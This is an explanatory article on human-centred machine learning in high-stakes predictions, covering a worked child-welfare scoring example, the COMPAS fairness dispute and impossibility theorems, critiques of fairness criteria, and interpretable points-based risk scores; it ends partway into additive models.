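# Human-centred machine learning in high-stakes prediction: explainability, fairness, generalisability and trust

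## What human-centred machine learning asks of predictions about people

Human-centred machine learning is a set of practices for building, evaluating, deploying and criticising machine-learning systems that gives human and social concerns as much weight as technical innovation. In machine learning, a programmer supplies many past cases instead of writing out rules, and an algorithm uses them to fit a model that turns the facts of a new case into an output. When the cases are people, the output is often a prediction, for instance that a patient will develop a disease, that a borrower will default or that police will arrest a defendant again. Doctors, lenders and judges then use these predictions to make decisions that affect those people.

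The definition follows one that Chancellor (2023) proposed in *Toward Practices for Human-Centered Machine Learning*, after nearly a decade of work on models for detecting signs of mental illness in social media posts. Colleagues kept asking what counts as human-centred, such as whether interviews do, or a study of a system's racial disparities by someone who never built anything. Chancellor found that the usual answers reduced the term to a list of values (above all fairness), methods (such as interviews and observation of users) or domains (such as health). Judged by domain alone, a hospital model would count even if its builders never spoke to a nurse or a patient. Chancellor prefers to define the term by practices, because a team can act on them at every stage, from choosing a problem to running the finished system. Hughes, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Centred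 Explainable AI*, reviewed 35 papers and similarly defined human-centred explanation as a design process rather than a technique.

Chancellor asks for "an equivalent focus" on the human side but gives no scale for checking whether the focus is equivalent. Chancellor instead offers the looser test of examining how a team conceived, carried out and evaluated the project.

### Where the idea came from

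The phrase is older than the present success of machine learning. Chancellor traces it to engineers of the 1970s who wrote of "human-oriented design" to distinguish their work from purely technical projects, and cites a paper from the proceedings of Human Choice and Computers, a conference held in Vienna in April 1974. According to RAND's *International Human Choice and Computers*, a summary of the proceedings, the trade unionists, social scientists and computer technologists there were each dismayed that others saw them as tools of management. Hawgood, Land and Mumford, British researchers who wanted to design work and technology together, partly blamed many failures of computer systems on designers who knew too little about human needs and motivation.

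Chancellor builds on Gasson's (2003) version of the idea, set out in *Human-Centered Vs. User-Centered Approaches to Information System Design*. Gasson argues that designers should ask what can be produced, which is a technical question, and also what should be produced, which is a social one, and credits this pair of questions to earlier writers. Gasson criticises "user-centred" design for taking the problem as settled and working on making the solution usable. In one example, a company wanted its shop-floor workers to control an automated manufacturing process. It found no such system on the market because designers had assumed that managers wanted to take control away from workers, and a more usable interface would not have fixed that.

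Machine-learning researchers took up the term at workshops held alongside CHI, a large academic conference on human-computer interaction. In *Human-Centered Machine Learning*, Gillies, Fiebrink and colleagues (2016) focused mostly on people who build and use machine-learning tools, such as a musician training a computer to respond to gestures. They wanted researchers to recognise the human work of gathering data, tuning algorithms and deciding what to model. Two more workshops took place on 4 May 2019 (Microsoft, *Where is the Human*, 2019). Chancellor helped to organise one. The other, which Ramos, Suh and colleagues (2019) describe in *Emerging Perspectives in Human-Centered Machine Learning*, added explanation and fairness to the agenda. Its organisers pointed to scores that can influence a judge's parole decision, and to the European Union's data protection law, which lets people contest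 automated decisions.

Human-centred machine learning began to consider the people its predictions are about somewhat late, and naming them did not guarantee them much of a place in the research. Chancellor, Baumer and De Choudhury (2019), in *Who is the “Human” in Human-Centered Machine Learning*, studied how 55 papers that predict mental health from social media describe the people in their data. Many treated the person as a data point for training and optimisation, often while also presenting that person as the one the work was meant to help. Two of the three researchers had papers of their own in the set.

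### High stakes, and the five practices

A prediction is high-stakes because of the decision that depends on it, so the same number can be harmless in a research file but serious when an official uses it to make a decision about someone. In *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018) single out decisions with direct consequences for individual rights and personal opportunities. They argue that algorithms that can damage people's rights deserve far more regulatory scrutiny than algorithms that process objects.

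When a teacher phones a county child-welfare hotline to say that a pupil may be in danger, a call screener must decide whether to send an investigator. Software can combine the county's records on the family into a risk score, a number meant to express how likely some bad outcome is. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool of this kind. A needless investigation frightens a family and may be the first step towards losing a child, but if the screener misses a real case, a child may be left with someone who is hurting them.

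Chancellor's first practice is to check that machine learning is the right approach at all. *Compounding Injustice* (2020), a paper on prediction in criminal justice, recounts a serious argument in its favour, made by Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Obermeyer in 2015, that many policy decisions need only a good forecast. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know if it will rain, not why, and they argued that bail decisions could gain from prediction in a similar way. The comparison fits the hotline less well, because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, whereas an investigation changes what happens to the family and so changes the records from which the next model learns. This problem is called decision dependency. And if the county has too few investigators or nothing to offer a struggling parent, a better ranking of calls will not supply either. Chancellor's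 own example is a filter meant to spare content moderators from graphic posts, which would have left their unsafe working conditions unchanged. Chancellor advises asking the people concerned what they need before building anything, and accepting that the answer may be no model.

The second practice is to recognise that a problem statement takes a position. Chancellor's starkest example is software that predicts criminality from police photographs. Its builders have already decided that people with police photographs are the right people to learn from and that faces carry the information. Chancellor admits to a milder version, framing mental illness as a yes-or-no state, which left out relapse and recovery. At the hotline, the target (what the county wants to predict) is serious harm to a child, which no database records directly. The builders might use a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands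 in for the target, such as whether a court removes the child from home within two years. Whoever picks that proxy takes the position that courts remove the right children. Teams following this practice write down such assumptions, who made them, and what experience they drew on.

Definitions of human-centred machine learning differ on who the "human" is. A rival definition from Kaluarachchi, in *Human-Centered Machine Learning*, keeps "the human/user" at the centre of development, treating the two words as synonyms. Chancellor objects that facial recognition at an airport also affects passers-by in the background, the people whose photographs trained the system and the people who refuse to use it. The wider term "stakeholder" covers anyone who uses a system, gets a score from it, supplied its data or answers for it. The hotline's only user is the screener, but its stakeholders also include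 the child, the parents, the families whose old case files trained the model, the investigators, and the officials who must defend the system in public. A mother who avoids a public clinic to stay out of the county's records is also a stakeholder, though she may never appear in the data.

The fourth practice is to value other disciplines as equal contributors. Chancellor notes that computer scientists have readily borrowed from economics and biology but still argue over whether work that draws on sociology or gender studies is computing research. Knowledge from other fields can help even with mundane tasks such as interpreting a survey category. *Mapping of machine learning approaches for description, prediction, and causal inference* (Leist, Klee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an education category labelled "other". The category may be predictive in a model, but someone who knows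 the survey will know that it mixes people with very little schooling and people with foreign degrees.

Last, Chancellor asks teams to plan for social as well as technical failure. When a language system handles African-American Vernacular English badly, an engineer can measure the errors, but the failure also lies in the builders' choice of whose speech to prioritise. The hotline's score could have acceptable error rates while screeners gradually stop reading what the caller said. No metric computed from the score would reveal this, so Chancellor wants technologists to study their systems in use and find out whom the failures affect and how those people cope.

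Chancellor's article is based on experience and earlier scholarship. It does not compare projects that followed the five practices with projects that did not, so the practices are best read as well-argued advice.

### How a score becomes a decision

The figures here are invented. Suppose the hotline takes 1,000 calls, each about a different child, and courts later remove 100 of those children. The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome, is 10%. The county sets a threshold, the score above which the system flags a child for investigation. The table shows the results for two thresholds.

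| | Threshold at 20% | Threshold at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, has the outcome | 60 | 80 |
| Flagged, does not have it | 90 | 180 |
| Not flagged, has the outcome | 40 | 20 |
| Not flagged, does not have it | 810 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 90 of 900 = 10% | 180 of 900 = 20% |
| False negative rate | 40 of 100 = 40% | 20 of 100 = 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 60 of 150 = 40% | 80 of 260 = 31% |

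The false positive rate is the share of children without the outcome whom the system flags. The false negative rate is the share of children with the outcome whom it fails to flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged children who have the outcome. Lowering the threshold halves the number of missed children and doubles the number of needless investigations. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because the 20% threshold classifies 870 of 1,000 children correctly, while a rule that flagged nobody would classify 900 correctly.

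Positive predictive value also depends on the base rate. Write *p* for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate. Then

PPV = (1 − FNR) × *p* ÷ [(1 − FNR) × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*)].

If the same model were used at the 20% threshold in a county where courts remove only 50 children in 1,000, and both error rates stayed the same, it would flag 30 children with the outcome and 95 without. Its positive predictive value would fall from 40% to 24%. Base rates can also differ between two groups within a single county, and the mathematical dispute over fairness criteria starts from such differences.

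Calibration concerns the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. A model is calibrated if, of the children scored at 30%, about 30% have the outcome, and likewise at every other score. A screener can then read each score as a probability, but calibration alone is not enough. If 100 of 1,000 children had the outcome, a model that scored every child at 10% would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the screener identify which children to worry about.

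Calibration also cannot determine where the threshold should be, because someone has to judge how bad each kind of error is, and the data do not contain that judgement. Suppose a needless investigation does harm *a*, a missed child suffers harm *b*, and investigating prevents *b*. For a child with calibrated score *s*, investigating carries an expected harm of (1 − *s*) × *a* and doing nothing carries *s* × *b*. Investigating is better when *s* is greater than *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). A threshold of 10% therefore suits a county that considers a missed child nine times as bad as a needless investigation, and a threshold of 20% suits one that considers it four times as bad.

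### Three technical demands

Much of the technical work described as human-centred aims for explainability, fairness and generalisability. Leist and colleagues treat all three as parts of "trustworthy" machine learning.

Explainability means that people can learn why the model gave the score it did. The model can be interpretable, meaning simple enough for a person to follow from the facts of the case to the prediction, or a separate method can produce a post-hoc explanation afterwards. Explanations are expected to affect trust by letting people check predictions. For example, a screener who can see that a high score rests on old calls about a former partner can discount it. The family would use the same information to seek a remedy. Riedl (2019), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, argues that people without technical training seldom want to inspect a system's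 workings; they want a remedy, and an explanation is the first step towards choosing one.

Leist and colleagues define a fair model as one that does not discriminate against social or minority groups. By this they mean that every group has an equal chance of a desirable outcome, which is only one of several competing definitions of fairness. Parents who believe that their poverty or race counts against them in the score have good reason not to trust it, however accurate it is on average.

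Generalisability is how well a model's performance holds for people, places and times it was not built on. A model can generalise poorly because it overfits, learning the quirks of its training data along with the real pattern, or because the relationships it learned change. Leist and colleagues give the example of poverty, which may come to predict children's health less well as the social causes of poverty change. A county that buys a hotline model from elsewhere, or keeps its own for ten years, assumes that the relationships in the old records still hold.

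### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Leist and colleagues write that users and society need to accept machine learning, and that in one word it needs to be "trustworthy". This combines acceptance with trustworthiness, but a system is trustworthy if it deserves people's trust, whether or not they trust it.

In a case Riedl describes, researchers collected the explanations that people gave while doing a task, then trained a neural network to translate an automated agent's internal state into explanations of the same style. These rationales increased feelings of trust, rapport and comfort among non-experts. But the method is designed to produce what a person would plausibly say in the agent's place, and Riedl himself calls it layering one black box on another. A developer who measured only trust would have recorded an improvement even though the agent was no better at its task.

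Reliance is something people do, so a screener may distrust the score and still follow it, perhaps because every departure needs a supervisor's signature. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The override rate does not measure this, because it includes both good and bad overrides. At the 20% threshold, the invented model makes 130 mistakes in 1,000 calls. Suppose screeners override it in 100 of those calls, a rate of 10%. If 70 overrides correct a mistake and 30 spoil a correct prediction, the total falls to 90 mistakes, but it rises to 170 if those proportions are reversed.

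### What each kind of evidence can show

Gillies and colleagues warned in 2016 that the quantitative tests of machine learning are hard to connect with the methods for studying people who use it. The evidence on high-stakes prediction comes from both kinds of research and from the law.

Mathematicians can prove which properties of a score are compatible. These proofs hold in every county, but they cover only properties that someone has expressed as a formula. With recorded data, researchers can count a model's errors on past cases and compare models, but earlier decisions affected the outcomes they see. Neither kind of work requires anyone to look at a score. Experimenters show people predictions and can establish the effects of explanations by assigning them at random, but their participants usually are not making decisions that affect a family's future.

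Auditors examine systems already in use and can find unequal treatment that the owner missed or did not disclose, though its cause is often harder to identify. Field researchers can observe what screeners do after receiving a score and what then happens to families. They have more trouble separating the effects of new software from those of other changes, because an agency tends to change its staffing and rules at the same time. Interviews and surveys can reveal harms that nobody thought to record and what people consider fair. They are less reliable on behaviour, because screeners who say they distrust the score may still follow it routinely. Statutes and court rulings establish an agency's duties to the people it scores, such as the duty to give reasons, and these bind the agency whether or not anyone has shown that they help those people.

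## Mathematical definitions of fairness and why they cannot all hold

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 a news organisation and a software company looked at the same risk scores and disagreed about whether they were fair to Black defendants. The scores came from COMPAS, a commercial tool that many American courts use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. It rates each defendant from 1 to 10, using a questionnaire that covers topics such as past arrests, work and housing, but not race.

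The accusation comes from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Its reporters obtained the scores of people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and searched public records for new arrests over the next two years. They counted people as flagged if they scored 5 or more, which COMPAS labels "medium" or "high" risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
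|---|---|---|
| Flagged, arrested again | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not arrested again | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, arrested again | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not arrested again | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on COMPAS's error rates. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, it had failed to flag a much larger share of white defendants than Black defendants.

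Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that flagged defendants in both groups reoffended at similar rates, and the bottom row of ProPublica's own table supports this. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) reanalysed the data and found that the scores were approximately calibrated for both races and that predictive values were similar at ProPublica's cutoff and at stricter ones. ProPublica answered that Northpointe was describing how the test looks to judges, and that it looks very different to a defendant wrongly classified as a future criminal.

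Both sides calculated correctly but divided by different totals. The 805 Black defendants whom COMPAS flagged mistakenly make up 37% of all the Black defendants it flagged, which is the share that matters to a judge looking at a flag, and 45% of the Black defendants with no new arrest, which matters more to a defendant who will not be arrested again.

The gap in error rates is fairly robust. When ProPublica raised the cutoff, which some critics thought too low, and counted only scores of 8 or more as flags, Black defendants were three times as likely as white ones to get a false flag. Chouldechova found that, among people who were not arrested again, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times higher for Black defendants, and still 1.7 times higher after adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge. However, ProPublica's data contained a mistake, which *ProPublica's COMPAS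 Data Revisited* (2019) traces to the screening dates that the reporters included. It raised the overall two-year rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%, distorting the base rates and predictive values in the table, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

### Six definitions of fairness

In the formulas below, Y is 1 if a person has the outcome and 0 if not. Ŷ is 1 if the system flags the person, S is the risk score, and G is the person's group, a or b. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) is the share of group a that the system flags.

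Demographic parity requires the system to flag the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

The moral idea is that groups should receive benefits and burdens in proportion to their size. Chouldechova thinks this suits hiring and admissions, where the law may require it, but finds it hard to justify for predicting reoffending. When base rates differ between groups, even perfectly accurate predictions violate it.

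Equalised odds, which was in effect ProPublica's standard, compares only people whose outcomes were the same:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and for y = 1

Both groups then have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The thought is that people who behave alike should get like treatment, whatever their group. Equality of opportunity keeps only the half of this rule that concerns people with Y = 1:

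P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

Equal opportunity fits cases where a positive prediction brings a benefit. If Y = 1 means that a borrower would repay, the bank must approve the same share of good borrowers in each group, but it may wrongly approve bad borrowers at different rates.

Calibration within groups is a condition on the score itself, at every value s:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b) = s

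The moral basis of calibration is that a score should be equally good evidence about everyone who receives it. Without calibration, a judge who wanted accurate forecasts would have a reason to read the same score differently for Black and white defendants. Northpointe defended COMPAS using predictive parity, a version of calibration for flags that requires equal positive predictive values across groups. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity, because the flagged members of one group may have scores further above the threshold than those of the other.

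Individual fairness does without groups. Write M(x) for the prediction about a person with features x, d(x, x′) for how much two people differ in ways that matter to the decision, and D for the difference between their predictions. The requirement is

D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

so that people who are nearly alike get nearly the same prediction. The hard part is choosing d. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, an entry by Deborah Hellman, imagines a bank that rejects a Black applicant and accepts a white one with a higher income. Whether the bank has treated like cases differently depends on whether income is separate from race or partly constitutes it.

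Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have had the same chance of a flag if they had belonged to the other group:

P(Ŷ(G←a) = 1 | X = x, G = a) = P(Ŷ(G←b) = 1 | X = x, G = a)

Here X is the information the system has about the person, and Ŷ(G←b) is the prediction they would have received as a member of group b, after changing everything that group membership affects. The moral idea is that someone's race or sex should not be a cause of the prediction. Applying this idea requires a causal model of how race or sex affects a life, and some philosophers doubt that such a model makes sense. Hellman describes hiring software that is not given an applicant's sex but favours people with mathematics degrees. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that being steered towards mathematics is part of what it is to be male in our society, so there is no clear way to change the applicant's sex while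 holding the rest of the person fixed.

An outsider can check the group criteria from a list of predictions and outcomes without inspecting the model, which helps explain why these criteria dominated the argument over COMPAS.

### Why equal predictive value forces unequal error rates

Chouldechova showed that ProPublica's complaint and Northpointe's defence were consequences of the same arithmetic. The starting point is the hotline formula for positive predictive value, in which right flags make up *p* × (1 − FNR) of a group and wrong flags make up (1 − *p*) × FPR. The ratio of wrong flags to right ones is therefore

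[(1 − *p*) × FPR] ÷ [*p* × (1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV.

Solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must also differ. The derivation does not depend on how the predictions were made, so it applies equally to a judge's intuitive predictions.

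Two invented groups, A and B, each have 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20% respectively. In both, the false negative rate is 40% and the positive predictive value is 60%. The last column shows the effect of raising group B's false positive rate to 40% to match group A's.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B with FPR forced to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 | 120 |
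| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 | 320 |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 = 40% | 80 of 800 = 10% | 320 of 800 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 300 of 500 = 60% | 120 of 200 = 60% | 120 of 440 = 27% |

The change equalises the error rates by wrongly flagging another 240 members of group B. It finds no new cases and helps nobody in group A. A formal fairness constraint can push a system towards such a change, even though nobody would propose it openly. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues argue that popular fairness constraints often harm marginalised groups and can leave every group worse off.

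One could instead lower group A's false positive rate to 10% and keep its predictive value at 60%. The identity then requires a false negative rate of 85%, so the system would find only 75 of the 500 people with the outcome. Chouldechova did the same calculation for COMPAS and found that matching the false positive rate for white defendants at equal predictive value would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who were arrested again, up from 28%. Chouldechova suggests that it may be better, at least in some cases, to let predictive values differ, for instance by setting a separate threshold for each group.

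The choice of fairness definition matters because flagged defendants can receive harsher penalties. If every flagged defendant receives the same extra sentence, the average sentence for people who would not reoffend differs between groups by the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and an extra 12 months, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than their white counterparts.

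### The theorem for risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores before anyone sets a threshold. They considered calibration within groups and two "balance" conditions, which require both groups to have the same average score among people who have the outcome, and likewise among people who do not. They showed that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

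A short argument shows why. Let *u* be the average score of people without the outcome and *v* the average score of people with it. The balance conditions make *u* and *v* the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so *p* × *v* + (1 − *p*) × *u* = *p*, which rearranges to

*u* = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × (1 − *v*).

For a base rate of 50% this gives *u* = 1 − *v*, and for a base rate of 20% it gives *u* = (1 − *v*) ÷ 4. Both equations can hold for the same *u* and *v* only if *v* = 1 and *u* = 0, so that everyone with the outcome scores 100% and everyone else scores zero. If prediction is less than perfect, *u* or *v* must differ between the groups. For example, if people with the outcome average 70% in both groups, then under calibration people without it must average 30% in the first group and 7.5% in the second.

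Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all three conditions, but a useful model may still fail them. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this exception by giving everyone the same score, which meets the conditions but, as at the hotline, helps nobody.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) point out in *The Pokémon Theorem* that researchers on educational and employment tests had already shown in the 1960s and 1970s that several definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. They also prove a broader version, in which a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of three conditions when base rates differ: the same distribution of scores in each group, the same distribution among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning for each score. So even without calibration, a score cannot satisfy both demographic parity and equal error rates at every threshold unless it carries no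 information about the outcome.

### How much has to give

The theorems rule out exact equality, but a county or a court might accept small differences. Suppose a tool had COMPAS's overall error rates, 32% for false positives and 37% for false negatives, in both groups. With the base rates in ProPublica's data, its positive predictive value would be 67% for Black defendants and 56% for white ones. An 11-point gap in predictive value would have replaced two error-rate gaps of about 20 points each. Chouldechova likewise found that letting predictive values differ even slightly allows a wide range of error rates. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) summarises a later empirical study by Bell and colleagues, which found that several criteria can often be approximately satisfied in practice, and more so with better models.

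Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which the data must come closer to equal base rates or perfect prediction as the permitted differences shrink towards zero. Moderate tolerances can still be met when the base rates are fairly close. There is much less scope for this with the invented groups above, where equal error rates came with predictive values of 60% and 27%.

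Matsui Smola and Smola give a lower bound on the compromise for yes-or-no decisions. The gap between the groups' flagging rates, plus the larger of the gaps in their true and false positive rates, must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by the amount by which the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate in either group. Suppose a rule finds 60% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of other people in both invented groups, whose base rates differ by 30 points. The minimum is 30% × 50%, or 15 points, which is exactly the gap between the 35% of group A and the 20% of group B that the rule flags. If the base rates were two points apart, the minimum would be one point.

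Even when a difference between groups is small enough to be acceptable, a statistical test may not confirm that it is. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments of Machine Learning*, a paper on medical models, describes a case in which two groups have equal error rates but different rates of disease. The gap in positive predictive value is within the permitted margin, but a test is less likely to confirm this as the gap approaches the margin.

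Elzayn and Goldin's own result concerns scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily for each group. They add up two weighted totals, one for miscalibration within groups and one for imbalance between people with the same outcome, and prove that

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × [P(G = a | Y = 1) − P(G = a | Y = 0)].

The bracket is group a's share of the people who have the outcome minus its share of the people who do not. In ProPublica's counts, Black defendants are 66% of those arrested again and 55% of the rest, so the bracket is about 0.12. Redesigning the model cannot change that number, but a more accurate model makes the total smaller. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one form to the other, and one that reduces accuracy increases the total. Accuracy and fairness therefore do not always compete,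 but the terms can be positive or negative, so a small total can hide two large unfairnesses in opposite directions.

Some researchers try to avoid the conflict by changing the fairness conditions. Reich and Vijaykumar require the score to be calibrated but require equal error rates only for the flags, and show when both are possible. If base rates differ, Chouldechova's identity implies that flags with equal error rates must have different predictive values. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, replace calibration with a weaker condition, "Spanning", that is compatible with equalised odds in non-trivial cases.

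Elzayn and Goldin also show that the impossibility need not hold for outcomes that come in degrees. Suppose families' need is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a model's only input is whether a family is in the upper or lower half, so it predicts 0.75 or 0.25. One group makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower, but within each half, group membership is unrelated to need. The predictions are then calibrated for both groups, and families with equal need get equal predictions, even though the groups differ in need and the model is far from perfect. The example is deliberately simple, but it suggests that turning a graded outcome into a yes or no can create a conflict between fairness definitions.

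Chouldechova's identity takes the base rate as given, but people may change their behaviour in response to a decision rule. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that a designer can then construct rules with equal error rates and equal predictive values, even for groups in quite different circumstances. The identity still holds for the resulting behaviour, so such rules must work by equalising the groups' base rates. That is conceivable for repaying loans, which borrowers partly control, but much less so for developing a disease.

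Matsui Smola and Smola's main theorem is more pessimistic. It states that no finite checklist of criteria can certify that a model is fair. Each criterion compares an average in one group with the same average in the other, and two groups can match on any finite number of averages and still differ, just as two different lists of numbers can have the same mean and variance. There will therefore always be another criterion that the model fails, even if base rates are equal. But the proof treats any difference between the groups' data as potentially unfair, and many such differences harm nobody. The theorem is a good reason not to treat a passed checklist as a certificate of fairness, but it does not establish that every model is unfair to someone.

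### Whether fairness requires these criteria at all

Violating some of the criteria is no loss if they have little to do with fairness. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) examines eleven criteria and argues that only calibration within groups could be necessary for fairness. A single clearly fair algorithm that violates the others is enough to show that they are not necessary.

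In Hedden's example, each person is randomly given a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly sent to room A or room B. An algorithm reads the mark, reports it as the risk score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do as well. Room A happens to contain 12 people with coins marked 0.75 and 8 with coins marked 0.125, while room B has 10 marked 0.6 and 10 marked 0.4. If the coins land in exactly these proportions, each room gets ten heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the false negative rates are 10% and 40%, and the positive predictive values are 75% and 60%. The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there have chances closer to 50%. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness but are not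 unfair in themselves.

In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) argued against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Long thinks fairness requires giving equal weight to the harm that errors cause each group. If wrongly high bail harms poor defendants more, that can justify a different threshold for them.

Hedden's critics argue that his coin example shows little about fairness to people. Hedden accepts that race, unlike the rooms in his example, is a basis of historical oppression and influences the features from which algorithms predict, but replies that one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary for fairness. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises an argument by Hertweck and three colleagues that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. If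 so, a criterion could be necessary for defendants even if it is not for coins. Lazar and Stone, whom Hellman discusses, say that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and could be improved without unreasonable cost to others. The coin example does not refute this, because no prediction can improve on a coin's true chance. COMPAS might also pass their test, since ProPublica found that it ranked 62.3% of pairs correctly for Black defendants and 62.5% for white defendants.

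Others think calibration has received too little criticism. Hu argues that unless a score predicts perfectly, one calibrated for Black and white people, or for men and women, will still be miscalibrated for some other group to which a person belongs. The score therefore does not mean the same thing for everyone who receives it. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, observes that in ordinary hiring we do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and sees no clear reason to judge algorithms differently.

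According to the Stanford entry, *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (Beigang, 2023) keeps both sides' criteria, predictive parity and equalised odds, but applies them to matched pairs of people who differ only in their group, to see whether both can hold there. The proposal faces the same objection as counterfactual fairness, because it assumes that one can separate race from everything that goes with it.

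Hedden seems right that a gap in error rates does not prove that a prediction is unfair. But the defendants in Broward County had reason to complain about decisions, which Hedden agrees can be unfair even when the prediction is not. Mayson and Grant both note that a high false positive rate looks unjust if a flag leads to jail, but not if it leads to helpful services. Babic and Johnson King ask whether the people responsible care equally about each group, and look for evidence in the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In ProPublica's counts, COMPAS made 151 false positives per 100 false negatives for Black defendants and 76 per 100 for white defendants. Hellman has also proposed this ratio as a warning sign, but cautions that it too varies with the base rate, so a difference between groups can justify an inquiry but does not prove unfairness.

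### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

All of these comparisons assume that the records show who had the outcome. ProPublica and Northpointe both used arrests to stand in for crimes. Chouldechova cites federal statistics for 2015 in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably did reoffend. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in the other, the comparison between groups can mislead.

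An invented example shows how badly uneven policing can distort fairness measures. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 people, of whom 400 reoffend. In each group, a tool flags 300 of the reoffenders and 120 of the other 600 people, so its true error rates and predictive values are the same for both groups. If police catch 80% of reoffenders in the first group and 50% in the second, whether or not the tool flagged them, the records will show base rates of 32% and 20%, false positive rates of 26% and 34%, and positive predictive values of 57% and 36%. The tool now appears biased against the second group, and the impossibility theorems appear to apply, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. Raising the threshold for the second group in response would give the less heavily policed group an unjustified advantage.

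More analysis of the same records would not reveal the mistake, because the records do not distinguish undetected crime from no crime. The Stanford entry mentions the partial remedy of counting only arrests for violent crime, since researchers think policing practices skew those figures less.

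## What counts as an explanation of a prediction, and what it can prove

A person who can read a model sometimes notices a mistake that no test on the records would reveal. Developers can give people something to read by building an interpretable model or by adding a post-hoc explanation to a model of any complexity. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so the explanation always matches the model. A post-hoc explanation only summarises the model, so it may leave out or misstate something a family or doctor needs to know.

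### Points scores and additive models

Doctors used interpretable models long before machine learning. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) gives the example of CHADS2, a points score for the risk of stroke. A panel of experts chose the risk factors it counts and the points for each.

| Fact about the patient | Points |
|---|---|
| Congestive heart failure | 1 |
| High blood pressure | 1 |
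| Aged 75 or over | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 |
| Earlier stroke or mini-stroke | 2 |

A total of 0 means a 1.9% risk, 2 means 4.0%, 4 means 8.5% and 6 means 18.2%. An 80-year-old with diabetes scores 2, and the doctor can see at once that an earlier stroke would have roughly doubled the risk. The doctor can also see that the score leaves out factors such as smoking, and allow for them.

Ustun and Rudin wrote a program that learns such points from past cases. It searches for small whole numbers that fit the data well, with a penalty for every extra fact, and turns a total *s* (including a fixed starting number) into a probability:

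p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

Each point then multiplies the odds of the outcome by about 2.7. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a score of this kind for arrest within three years of release from prison. A total of 0 means a 27% risk, 1 means 50% and 2 means 73%. Being 18 to 24 at release adds a point and being 40 or over subtracts one, so a defendant who objects to being scored on age can see exactly how much it counts. *FasterRisk* (2022) applies a similar method to loan default and breast cancer.

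Finding the best points is computationally hard, but Ustun and Rudin's program can prove when it has found them. If the best possible score with five facts still predicts badly, the developer can rule out a poor search as the cause and knows that five facts are too few.

An additive model replaces the points with a curve for each fact:

log-odds = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

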